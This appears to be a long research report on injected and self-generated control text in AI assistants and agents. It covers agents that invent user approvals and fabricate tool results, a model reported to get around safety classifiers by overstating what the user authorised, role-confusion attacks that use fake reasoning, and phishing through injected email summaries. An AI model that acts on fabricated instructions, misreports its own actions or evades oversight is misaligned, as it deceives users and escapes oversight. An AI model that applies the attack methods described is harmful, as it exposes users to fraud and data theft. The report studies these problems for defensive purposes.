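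Later evidence gives little support to Torrielli's two broader conclusions. In his tests, instructions at the start of a paper worked better than those at the end, by 13.55 percentage points on ChatGPT and 9.95 on Gemini, and he suggests this is because attention gives early tokens more weight. But Wanjura and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable to instructions at the end, and that position made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Torrielli also argues that the better a model follows instructions, the more easily it follows the wrong ones. But GPT-4o mini, the least capable model Wanjura and colleagues tested, raised its scores by nearly 20 percentage points, far more than the stronger models did.

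The two studies still differ on how easily hidden text influences a leading chatbot, probably in part because of the wording. Wanjura and colleagues used blunt demands for full marks, whereas Torrielli and colleagues disguised their instructions as internal notes or formal policy settings. The requests also differed, and there is less reason for a model to refuse to add a harmless phrase than to refuse to falsify a grade. For the same reason, a low hijack rate in a system card, where success means serious harm, is a poor guide to how often a model will include a third party's sentence in its answer.

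The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used this weakness in 2026 by hiding instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, telling language models to include telltale phrases. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that this caught about 2% of authors, who have to review other submissions, and that ICML rejected their papers. The 2% figure doesn't measure how often models copy such phrases, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a chatbot and then deleted the phrase, or used one that ignored the instruction.

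NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, set a similar trap the same year. In The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer says he saw the hidden instruction after converting a paper to a Word document. He assumed the paper's authors had planted it and initially rejected the paper, until he found hidden instructions in a second one.

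## How models produce control text that nobody supplied

Someone writes the hidden line in an invoice or a research paper, but models also write instructions that no person, web page or tool gave them. Some of these look like messages from the user, and the model that wrote them then follows them.

Most of the evidence comes from users who posted a screenshot or a log. Their reports show that an incident happened, but not how often such incidents occur. People are also more likely to notice an invented message that does damage than one that changes nothing.

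### Invented user turns

Young (2026) reported in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, an April post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's programming agent was sending messages to itself. While monitoring training runs in a loop, the agent sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" between checks and then acted on it. Some of these messages told it to monitor the runs differently, and it did. Young saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

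A commenter on the post had a similar experience with Opus 4.6 in March. Claude Code had offered to commit some changes (record them in the project's history) and update a file of standing instructions. Before the commenter answered, a notice appeared that a background agent had finished its experiment. It was followed by a message approving both steps and specifying a new default setting to put in the file. The commenter interrupted and wrote that he hadn't typed that message. Claude replied that the message had appeared to come from him and that it hadn't changed anything.

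*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, January 2026) describes a user message that Claude invented and then acted on. Dwyer had asked for a preview of an article and a list of its five worst typos or errors. Claude listed five, wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the errors in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" In another session, Claude asked whether to search again for some missing flight routes, then replied as Dwyer, thanking itself for the work so far and promising to check the remaining routes by hand.

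In most of these reports, it was the user's turn to speak. The assistant had asked a question or presented results, and the invented message was a plausible reply. A program that continues transcripts is likely to follow a question with an answer. In Young's loop and in the commenter's session, the agent also kept running without new human input.

According to a 2026 Anthropic release note, Claude Code's notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, to prevent the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The note confirms that such approvals happen but gives no rate. The new statement is just more text for the model to take into account, unlike an approval that the harness records outside the conversation.

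Models may also invent text when tool results are missing. In *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?*, Yurukusa (2026) describes issue 63538 in Claude Code's public bug tracker. Claude Code can run several tool calls at once, and if one fails, the harness may cancel the others and return empty results. The issue's title reports that Opus 4.8 then made up tool output "and even a user instruction". Yurukusa attributes this to the model filling the gap with what it expected to receive. This is plausible, but the account is second-hand, and Yurukusa sells a handbook on such failures.

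An invented tool result usually misinforms the reader without telling anyone what to do. Yurukusa (2026), in *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week*, describes a model that quoted a fare of $891 per person before its flight search had returned anything. The search then found a fare of about $645. An invented instruction is worse in one respect, because no later result will contradict it.

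### A prompt that Opus 5 completed itself

In July 2026, users in the LessWrong thread *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 could also write the user's side of an ordinary chat. When they sent it a short message that seemed incomplete, the model often wrote the missing part itself instead of asking for it. It produced requests from imaginary users, text-message transcripts and long conversations in which it wrote both sides under numbered headings. When the original poster asked why, it consistently claimed that the text had come from his prompt, much as Claude Code had attributed its own order to Dwyer.

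Not everyone could reproduce this. One user got invented text about 70% of the time. Another got none in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website but succeeded through Anthropic's developer interface. A third compared accounts and concluded that some never showed the behaviour, possibly because Anthropic routed their requests differently. Others later reported that the behaviour had stopped on the website. The successes through the developer interface make a fault in the website's software an unlikely cause.

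One output resembled the scripts people write to jailbreak models. It addressed Claude by name, told it that its identity was a mask, and ordered it to renounce its guidelines and reply only with a set phrase. Nobody had typed any of this. If an assistant wrote such a script into a summary, the next model to read that summary would receive it as an order. (A commenter who tried one of the invented prompts on three Claude models reports that none of them followed it.)

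Commenters noticed that many outputs were about mental illness, flattery or jailbreaks, and some suspected the model was reproducing material from its safety training. The thread's author thought people were more likely to post disturbing outputs than cooking recipes, though he also saw more safety-related text than he would expect. The exact wording of the prompt also affected the results. The thread is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic's training data contains.

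### How a model tells who is speaking

In several of these cases, Claude attributed its own text to the user. The best available account of how this could happen comes from Ye and colleagues, although they studied attacks by outsiders rather than invented turns. They describe role confusion, in which the model internally treats text as coming from the role it sounds like, whatever its label.

The researchers started with an attack on reasoning models, which write out their thoughts under a separate role label before they answer. Training teaches these models to act on the conclusions they reach there. The researchers had another model write fake reasoning in the target's style, arguing for complying with a prohibited request, and they put it in the user's message. They tested six OpenAI models from 2025, which complied with 0–4% of 313 harmful requests in their ordinary form. Adding the fake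 reasoning raised compliance to more than 80% for the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to 17–52% for the three GPT-5 models.

The style of the fake reasoning mattered much more than the quality of its argument. Reasoning that justified compliance by the colour of the user's shirt succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible reasoning. When another model rephrased the same arguments without the target's characteristic phrasing, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. These results are hard to explain if the models were evaluating the text as a user's argument, but easy to explain if they took it for a conclusion they had already reached.

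The researchers then looked for this mistake inside the models. For each token, every layer of a model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and estimates something about the token. A standard linear probe for roles gives role r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

where h is the hidden state, the w and b terms are numbers that the probe learns, and s runs over all the roles. There were five here: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool.

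The researchers trained the probe on passages of web text that were not conversations, and put each passage under all five labels. Since the words were the same every time, the probe could only tell the roles apart by the label's effect on the hidden state. Ordinary chats would have been poor training data because questions nearly always have the user label and analysis has the reasoning label, so the probe could have learned to recognise questions without learning anything about labels.

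They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, under three sets of labels:

| Labels on the conversation | Average probability that the reasoning text is the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| The user label on everything | 85% |

With correct labels, the user's messages scored only 3% and the assistant's answers 5%, so the probe could distinguish the roles. The second row is the most surprising because the probe had learned only what a label does to the hidden state, yet it gave almost the same score without one. Phrasing that sounds like reasoning must therefore change the hidden state in much the same way as the label does. In the third row, where the label and the style conflict, the probe's output matched the style, giving the reasoning text only a 2% probability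 of coming from the user.

A larger test had a similar result to the gardening chat, which is weak evidence on its own. The researchers took 200 real conversations and labeled the users' messages as tool output, as if they had come from a web page. Across four open-weight models, the probes still gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user, and never more than a 20% probability of coming from a tool.

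The probe's scores predict what models do, which the researchers take as evidence that it detects more than the type of text. This matters because a model could represent text as reasoning without treating it as its own. The researchers placed one fixed command, to send out a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which declared that the next text came from the user. The probe measured the command's own words, before the agent had written anything. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the command had the lowest user scores, and 70% in the group with the highest.

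This is good evidence that the scores are relevant to obedience, but it doesn't prove that role confusion causes all of it. The researchers changed the scores by changing the surrounding words, which may also have influenced the agent in other ways. They report that higher scores predicted more success even among framings that claimed the same role, so the explicit claim can't be the whole explanation.

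### Reading a role and writing one

An invented turn does harm only if a model writes a message that sounds like the user and then treats it as the user's. If the model writes such a message with probability w, and then treats it as the user's with probability r, both happen with probability w × r.

The role confusion study examines a closely related problem. An order to deploy an article sounds like something a user would write, so a model that judges roles by style could easily obey it, even though the order is in the model's own output. But the test on 200 conversations put user-like text under the tool label, while an invented turn normally begins under the assistant label. The researchers also probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, none of them from Anthropic. It is reasonable to guess that Claude makes the same mistake about its own text, but these experiments don't test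 that.

They did not measure w. Ye and colleagues point out that developers normally don't train models to predict the user's text, which should make w small. Models can still write user text, as Llama-3-Instruct did once software had supplied the opening of a user message. Claude Code wrote "Human:" without being given such an opening, and no published experiment explains why.

A commenter on Young's post suggested a more worrying reason, that training may reward a model both for obeying the user and for finishing a task by any means. The model could then satisfy both by inventing a user who permits it to skip a test. The reports are inconclusive. Both invented messages in Dwyer's case ended the task early, which fits the suggestion, but the approval in the commenter's session gave the agent more work. A fair test would count how often invented turns grant permission and how often they refuse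 it or ask for something harder.

### Three explanations of invented turns

In *Claude mixes up who said what* (April 2026), Dwyer first argued that the harness, Claude Code, was labelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why Claude was so sure that he had written them. He then added that several readers doubted this because people had reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website.

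The wording is another reason to doubt that a labelling error alone explains the message about the flights. The message thanked the assistant and promised that its writer would check a route by hand. A labelling error could turn reasoning into a user message, but it would not change the wording, so some model must have written those words in the user's voice before any harness could mislabel them.

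Harnesses do insert messages in the user's name, however. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript and treat it* (2026), a user of the code editor Cursor describes a session with Claude Opus 4.7 from May 2026. The agent had presented options A, B and C. A message then appeared in which the user seemed to choose B, with a date and the tags that Cursor puts around user requests. He had sent nothing, but the agent acted on it. The agent also received other messages he hadn't sent, with notice that its reply had been interrupted and an instruction to continue.

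Cursor's staff confirmed two separate faults. The editor's harness was adding the request to continue, even after complete replies. The model was also repeating the tags that structured its prompt, and because Cursor had not escaped them, they could look like a real user message. Together, the faults produced a loop of requests that counted against the customer's quota. Staff later reported that newer versions had made the first fault much less common and that they were still tracking the second.

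The second fault supports the explanation that a model sometimes fails to end its turn. It finishes its answer and continues into the next speaker's message, as a base model would, and the stop rule doesn't catch a name or tag written in ordinary letters. The transcript from Young's commenter also fits. Claude Code's display put an arrow next to the text the commenter had typed, but it gave the invented approval the same bullet as the model's replies. This isn't conclusive, because the notice about the background agent had that bullet too.

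The remaining explanation is that the model judges who is speaking by style. This explains why the model obeys the text and attributes it to the wrong speaker, but not why it writes the text. One of the other two explanations must account for the writing, so this one is an alternative to them only for what happens afterward. If the harness stored an invented message under the user label, the model could attribute it to the user by reading the label correctly, without any role confusion.

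Most likely, a model runs past the end of its turn, writes the reply it expects, and then mistakes that reply for the user's because of how it sounds. In some products the harness contributes to the problem or causes it outright. Dwyer also relays an observation that the problem tends to appear when a conversation nears the model's context limit. This might fit a further finding by Ye and colleagues that the later text appears, the less models treat it as a system message, even if it is labeled as one. But that result is about system messages, and nobody has published the same measurement for user turns.

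### What a token log would decide

A raw token log records every token that entered and left the model, including control tokens. It would separate most of these cases:

| What the log contains | What happened |
|---|---|
| The message is in the input, but the model never generated it | The harness inserted or replayed it |
| The model generated a stop token, then more text | The stop rule failed |
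| The model generated the message, and the harness sent it back under the user label | The model wrote it, and the harness mislabelled it |
| The model generated the message, it kept the assistant label, and the model obeyed it | The harness labelled it correctly, and the model treated its own text as an instruction |

Only the last case would point to role confusion, but a log doesn't record what happens inside the model. Confirming role confusion would require a probe on the same model, which only the developer can run if the weights are secret.

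The session files on a user's computer are less complete but still useful. According to Yurukusa, a user checked such a file in June 2026 after Opus 4.8 claimed to have run a tool, and found no record of the call. A session file could also show which role the harness gave an invented message. But if the harness had already parsed the output, the file couldn't show whether "Human:" was a control token or ordinary text.

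### Broken tool calls and stray metadata

Models also produce faulty structural syntax. OpenAI's example of a tool call header in the gpt-oss format sets a channel, a recipient (the function to run) and a content type such as JSON. The vllm-mlx document *harmony tool parser*, which describes a program that reads this format, lists three channels: analysis for reasoning, commentary for tool calls and final for the answer to the user.

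A model can write the right fields in the wrong order. Some gpt-oss models occasionally do this, according to *Sanitize malformed tool call recipients in Harmony parser* (eous, 2026), a proposed correction to vLLM, which runs open-weight models. After the function name "bash", the model should write a marker and the word "json". Instead it writes the marker that announces a channel, followed by "commentary". vLLM's parser then takes all of this as the function's name, so the harness receives a call to a function with a control token in its name instead of a call to bash. The proposed correction would make the parser strip the extra text.

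Claude models use a different format but can have similar problems. *Claude Code (Opus 4.8) Silently Corrupts All Tool Calls*, by edhiblemeer, describes long sessions in Japanese in which the opening tag of every tool call turned into an unrelated word such as "count". The harness no longer recognised the calls, so their contents, including file names, appeared in the chat as ordinary text. The problem persisted because the model copied the broken calls in its history as if they were correct. Models normally keep their formatting consistent by copying earlier examples, so one bad example can be enough to corrupt the calls that follow.

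In July 2026, the programmer Ronacher investigated failed tool calls by Opus 4.8 and could reproduce them only with another user's session. When he continued that session, the model failed about 20% of the time. Removing the earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate, and a strict mode for tool calls eliminated the failures in his runs. He suspects that Anthropic trained the model in a harness much like Claude Code, which tolerates certain mistakes, and that the model therefore learned to make them. He couldn't observe the training, but the drop in failures after he removed the reasoning shows that the preceding text also affects the failure rate.

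In February 2026, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, was putting Chinese gambling phrases in its messages and code. He noticed only after OpenAI flagged one of the responses. Another user then posted a session log from GPT-5.3-Codex in which a normal answer in Japanese ends with a question about whether a testing plan is acceptable. The same message continues with the word "assistant", the address of a function that runs shell commands, an Armenian word, a Chinese phrase about winning the lottery, and a JSON command that would print the date.

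The Armenian word means "commentary", which is also the name of the channel for tool calls in the gpt-oss format. The model therefore seems to have been writing a real tool call but got the header wrong. Because of this mistake, the harness recorded the whole text as the final answer and the task as complete, with no sign that the command ran. A more lenient parser might have found the function's address in the text and run the command, which would have been harmless in this case.

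The cause of the lottery phrases is unclear. A Chinese user on the forum explained that illegal online lotteries post such advertisements all over the internet, and suspected that the advertisements had contaminated OpenAI's training data. The user who posted the log saw Chinese only in long conversations, and not when he tried the same task with an older Codex model. But another user got similar phrases from GPT-5.2-Chat, which in one case then repeated the same function address until he restarted his server. OpenAI's support staff asked for more details and did not name a cause.

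Harness metadata can appear in answers too. In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, a user describes scheduled tasks whose reports were correct but ended with what looked like internal data about the schedule, including a field for the task's identifier, followed by unrelated Chinese words. The user thought that Codex was leaking this data, while another forum member suspected that the model had invented it. If the identifier matched the task's real one, the model almost certainly copied it from its input; if not, the model probably invented the metadata. A program that searches answers for such fields might act on them whether they were copied or invented.

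### Models that verify the user themselves

A model can also invent the authority behind an instruction. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user had helped to develop them. All five replied that they could not verify this. The researchers then asked each model to write ten questions that would distinguish a developer from an ordinary user, and afterward to judge the claim.

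| Model | Wrote a test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | No | Cannot verify |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Cannot verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Yes | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Yes | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Yes | Accepted the user as its developer |

The researchers had prepared the answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge. Qwen generated a reply that described them as too specific for an outsider and welcomed the user back to the team. Mistral had generated questions about an undisclosed dataset and internal measurements, although it had no records to check the answers against. ChatGPT also generated questions, but included the caveat that good answers would show knowledge, not identity.

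The reasoning is circular because the model chooses the questions, decides what a developer would know, and marks the answers itself. It never receives anything that an impostor couldn't supply, such as confirmation from a login system. Harder questions wouldn't help, because an impostor could get the answers from documents, former colleagues or another model.

Nobody supplied the verdict, but the user asked for the test and listed "Verified" as a possible result. The study therefore shows that some models can be led to produce such a verdict, not that they do so unprompted. It also reports only one outcome per model, so it doesn't show how often each model would repeat it.

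Abbas and Xu found no sign that the false identity gave the user more access. For Qwen and Mistral, the evidence is weak because it depends on the models' own answers about whether their permissions had changed, and both models had just been wrong about what they could verify. The test of Llama was better because the researchers asked it for secrets such as server names and passwords, and it refused. Llama had also claimed to see its internal settings, but it described cloud servers when it was running on a Windows computer.

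Newer models can also get a user's authority wrong. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught rare cases where the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. However, Anthropic found the model less likely than earlier ones to hallucinate inputs, which could include user messages as well as files.

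A false verdict becomes more dangerous if software saves it. Abbas and Xu give the example of a generated summary that lists the user's role as developer and the status as verified. They did not observe an agent acting on such an entry. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a similar error in a Claude Code session, where the summary recorded a result as confirmed although it came from a process that had been killed. If a later session reads "verified" in a summary, the word alone doesn't show whether a login system or a quiz produced it.

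## When a person reads the output

When an assistant's summary contains an order or the word "verified", the reader can't tell from the summary where it came from. A person who receives an order directly can at least look at who sent it, but the only sender visible to the summary's reader is the assistant.

This matters most for phishing, in which someone sends a message posing as a bank, a supplier or an employer and asks the recipient to pay, log in or open a file. People have learned to check such messages for an unfamiliar address, clumsy language or a link that doesn't match the company's name. A summary usually leaves these signs out. In Maya's summary of the invoice from Harrow Joinery, the fraudster's account number appeared beside the correct amount and due date, in the same neutral style.

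The wording often improves too, because the model rewrites the instruction in fluent prose. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives some idea of the effect on readers. Participants in its user study rated phishing emails written by a language model as natural, relevant and comparatively unsuspicious. But the model had also tailored the emails to their targets using public social media posts, so good prose was only part of the reason, and the study didn't test summaries.

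The reader's attitude changes too. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are somewhat suspicious of an unexpected email, but when they have given an assistant a job, they mainly want to know whether it is done. Maya could still catch the fraud by opening the invoice, since the account number in the summary appears nowhere in the visible text, but she asked for a summary to avoid reading the email.

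### Phishing through email summaries

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) described an email with hidden text that made Gemini, Google's assistant, add a false security warning to its summary. The warning looked like Google's own and urged the reader to call a phone number. The email needed no link or attachment, so a filter that looks for those would have found nothing. Google said at the time that it had seen no sign of attackers using the trick, according to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*. But that same month, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported attacks that hid prompts for AI assistants in harmless-looking emails.

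Microsoft's Copilot had a similar flaw until March 2026. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes tests of three places where Copilot summarises email: a button in Outlook, a chat pane beside the mailbox, and the workplace chat program Teams. The Outlook button refused a blunt injection but was less predictable when the email was longer and more ordinary. The chat pane was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to write a normal summary and then add the attacker's text, which could be a fake security alert with a link. Users probably don't know that Copilot's safeguards differ between these places.

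Permiso gives no success rates. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within a week of the report and finished patching it on 11 March. In *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, Underhill (2026) quotes Permiso's Andi Ahmeti, who was most struck by "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's window. Ahmeti's impression is plausible, but Permiso did not test it on users.

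A more widely reported case is supported by less evidence. ClawBeat's *Hidden Prompts Trick AI Into False Email Summaries* (2026), a machine-written digest of a Dark Reading report from 25 August, calls the technique novel, although Figueroa had described it a year earlier. The report is probably based on a laboratory test at the security firm Forcepoint, which matches it in subject and date.

Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, built a simple summariser on Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave it two emails that looked almost identical on the screen. One contained hidden text, which made up nearly half of what the model received. In all ten runs with that email, the summary gave a false date and a false invoice amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. It also left out a deadline and a person's name that were in the visible email. No summary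 mentioned the hidden text, which included an instruction not to mention it. The ten summaries of the clean email had none of these faults.

The ten successes were close to one success repeated, because Gibney had set the summariser to choose the most likely token every time. He also used one email, one model and no safeguards, and he acknowledges that this is the most vulnerable way to build such a system. ReversingLabs reports him as saying that the attack "succeeds reliably in production conditions", but his experiment can't support that because he didn't test a product that anyone uses.

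Better evidence of real attacks came in October 2026, when Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign aimed at both the person receiving an email and their AI assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the message looked like ordinary internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. It had a password-protected attachment that led to stolen passwords or malicious software, and hidden instructions that could make the assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. Someone who had ignored the email might then go back and open it. In an example very close to Maya's case, Barracuda also described an invoice email that contained instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details.

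Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Finding a hidden instruction in an email doesn't establish that any assistant followed it, or that a person then acted on the summary. Counting emails with hidden text would be a poor measure of these attacks, since some of that text has another purpose. IT Brew reports that an engineer at Sublime Security, an email security company, saw a few dozen cases of phishing emails in one week that were padded with invisible newsletters or a whole romance novel. The senders apparently hoped to make a spam filter that uses a language model classify the email as harmless, but the engineer had not seen this work.

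### Commands for the user to run

An assistant that can't run programs can still cause one to run by telling the user to run it. The user often has permissions that the assistant lacks, such as an administrator's password, and can dismiss a warning that would have stopped an automated process. Suppose someone asks for a summary of a web page about a printer fault, and an attacker has planted an extra step in the page. The summary ends with a command to paste into the terminal, a window for typed commands. The user wants to fix the printer, so the command looks like part of the fix.

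A shared chat can have the same effect without an injection in the reader's own session. Some assistants let users publish a conversation as a web page at the assistant's own address. The publisher chooses the questions and can steer the model into recommending a harmful command. A visitor who arrives from a search engine sees what looks like ordinary technical advice at a familiar company's address, although a stranger arranged it.

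In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested how readily people follow harmful instructions from a chatbot. They asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with help from what they called a new cybersecurity chatbot. The chatbot gave good advice for the first three of five tasks. Then the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters, opening network ports that should stay closed, or leaving the disk unencrypted. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it.

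This is useful evidence because the participants changed the settings of a working virtual Windows computer instead of saying what they would do. They were most suspicious of the advice on encryption and screen locks, which conflicted with their knowledge and intuition. They generally accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because it fitted their existing beliefs when the chatbot explained that one program might catch what another missed. A malicious command pasted from a summary would be harder to judge than any of this advice, because most people can't read it.

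The result may overstate how often people would comply at home. The participants couldn't search the internet to check the advice, and the task instructions were to ask the chatbot. Three rounds of good advice had also given them a reason to trust it. But real assistants give good advice most of the time too, so that part of the design is realistic.

### Approval requests that describe the wrong action

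Many products ask the user to confirm an action before an agent carries it out. TechRepublic's *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries* lists such confirmations among Google's defences for Gemini. A confirmation protects the user only if it describes what will actually happen, and an attacker may have influenced the description.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe attacks that forge information an agent relies on, such as the name of a comment's author, and need no injected order. In one attack on programming agents, a stranger's comment appears to the model to come from a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the project, and the agent runs the command in the comment. Asking the user for approval may not stop such an attack if the deceived agent also writes the request. The request might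 say that a maintainer has recommended a fix, and a user who reads it carefully would find it reasonable and approve the stranger's command.

Forged information is also more likely than injected orders to reach the user. In tests of agents with some of the best available defences, injected orders succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while forged data succeeded in up to 50%. Those defences try to stop a model from treating data as an instruction, but a model fooled by forged data is only treating false data as true.

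An approval request can also be accurate but tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short, routine-looking command that runs a script. The user sees the script's name, but approving the command authorises whatever the script contains. The conventional approval screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows even less, omitting the relevant policy, the agent's earlier steps and details of the action such as the recipient. A user might approve reading a customer list and later approve sending an email, without seeing that the email contains the list.

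An injection can also make an agent give a false report of what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an analysis of a public hacking competition, includes an attack on a shopping assistant whose user wanted to post a five-star review. The attacker used an injection to instruct the assistant to post a one-star review instead and tell the user that the five-star review was up. Under the competition's rules, an attack counted only if the assistant's answer contained nothing suspicious, so a user who checked the agent's work by reading its report would have missed every successful attack of this kind.

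### How often people notice

Li and colleagues ran the largest study of whether people notice when their assistant has been manipulated. They recruited 303 people online and gave each person three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or picking a software package. The researchers had manipulated the assistant in every task. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything in its output had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. They also gave different groups of participants different warnings.

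| Warning | Participants who noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder with every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% |

Before the tasks, about three quarters of the participants said they often check what AI systems produce. They may do so but look for other things. One participant trusted the assistant's logic and looked only for simple syntax errors.

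The individual percentages are less reliable than the general picture. The study's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results table lists 183, 60 and 60. If the table is right, the results for the reminder and the alert differ by only three people. The alert appeared when the assistant's output was suspicious, which a real product could only do if its software had already detected the problem. Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how often the same people would have suspected an assistant that hadn't been compromised.

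Li and colleagues also conclude that experts can be more vulnerable than other users. When the assistant recommended a malicious software package, none of the technical professionals noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others. This task is the closest in the study to giving the user a command to run, because installing a package puts someone else's code on the user's computer. However, each participant saw only a third of the tasks, so these groups are small. Across all tasks with the opening notice, 6.8% of professionals and 9.6% of the others noticed something. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that technical knowledge didn't help much.

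*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) measured less directly whether people notice attacks. Its participants watched agents under attack on websites and were as willing to hand tasks to an agent afterwards as before. The study suggests that they may not have realised they were watching attacks. But some may have noticed and considered the risk acceptable, so willingness to delegate is a weak measure of noticing.

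The evidence on approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests that come too often, comes mostly from user reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that gaps in the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do (some reports had both problems). Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. Neither source can show how often asking for approval prevents harm, because a user who refuses a bad request has little reason to report it.

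None of this is good evidence of how often people spot a manipulated summary. To test Ahmeti's impression, researchers would have to show people the same fraudulent order in an email and in an assistant's summary, include honest messages for comparison, and count how many people act on each. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* includes legitimate requests in its study of approvals, in which 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each. But only 20 people used each of the four approval screens it compares, so it could miss all but fairly large differences between them.

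### Whether the user can be the last filter

In January 2026, Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent for people who don't program. Its help page advised them to watch Claude for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) objected that it was unfair to ask this of ordinary users. He accepted that Anthropic was being honest about the risk, since no company can guarantee its defences will stop every future attack.

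The advice also assumes that the user gets a chance to intervene. Days after the launch, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack in which a document with hidden text made Cowork send one of the user's files to an attacker's account. The Decoder reports that the attack required no human approval. The user could have stopped it only by noticing the command as it ran and understanding where it would send the file.

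Vendors have a reasonable case for asking the user, though. Some questions depend on facts that only the user knows or can find out, such as whether Harrow Joinery has really changed banks, and better software can't deduce the answer from a forged email. Even critics of the current arrangement want to keep people involved. In *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), the software developer Apollo Raines argues that the defence has to be in the tools because people have not learned to distrust their assistants, but he still considers human sign-off on payments necessary.

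Willison's objection and the case for confirmations are compatible if they concern different questions. Maya can say whether her firm should pay a new account, because that is her job, but she can't be expected to judge whether an agent's behaviour indicates prompt injection.

Approval requests lose their value if the software makes them too often, even when the user can judge each one. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who approves everything without reading is right 999 times and saves effort. The habit is sensible on most days, and telling people to be more careful is unlikely to change it. Asking only about actions that are hard to undo would leave fewer requests to read. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval requests show whether the user could recover from the action, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation when recovery isn't possible.

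The important details should also come from the harness rather than the model's summary. If the harness copies the account number from the payment it is about to make and shows it beside the number the firm paid last time, Maya will see that they differ, whatever instructions the hidden line contained. She can then call Harrow using the phone number on an old invoice. A phone number in the summary would be no help, since the fraudster could have supplied that too, as in the false warning from Gemini.

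## When software reads the output

Maya may hesitate over an unfamiliar account number, but a program will act on any link, script or command in the right format, even if the model wrote it because of a stranger's email.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws, includes this problem in its 2025 list for language-model applications. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines it as insufficient validation, cleaning and handling of a model's output before it goes to other components. The entry separates this from overreliance, or depending too much on the output being accurate or appropriate. A newspaper that prints a wrong date from a chatbot has relied on it too much, but if the newspaper's website runs a script from the chatbot's answer, it has handled the output improperly, even if every fact in the answer is right. The two problems can overlap. In one of OWASP's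 scenarios, developers download malware because a model recommended a software package that didn't exist, which can only happen if they believe the model.

Because the prompt influences the output, OWASP compares the flaw to giving users "indirect access to additional functionality". If a shop's chatbot can query its database, customers who can't query it themselves may get the chatbot to write a query for them. With indirect injection, whoever sent an email or wrote a web page that the model reads also gains some of this access. This complicates OWASP's advice to treat the model like any other user, because a model that has just read a stranger's email may be following instructions from its user or from the stranger, and the two should have very different permissions.

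### Displays that fetch images

Chat assistants usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. To show an image, the chat software requests it from the web address in the answer. That address can contain extra text, which the server's owner sees. If an injection gets the model to put a private detail in an image address on the attacker's server, displaying the answer sends the detail to the attacker, even if the image doesn't exist.

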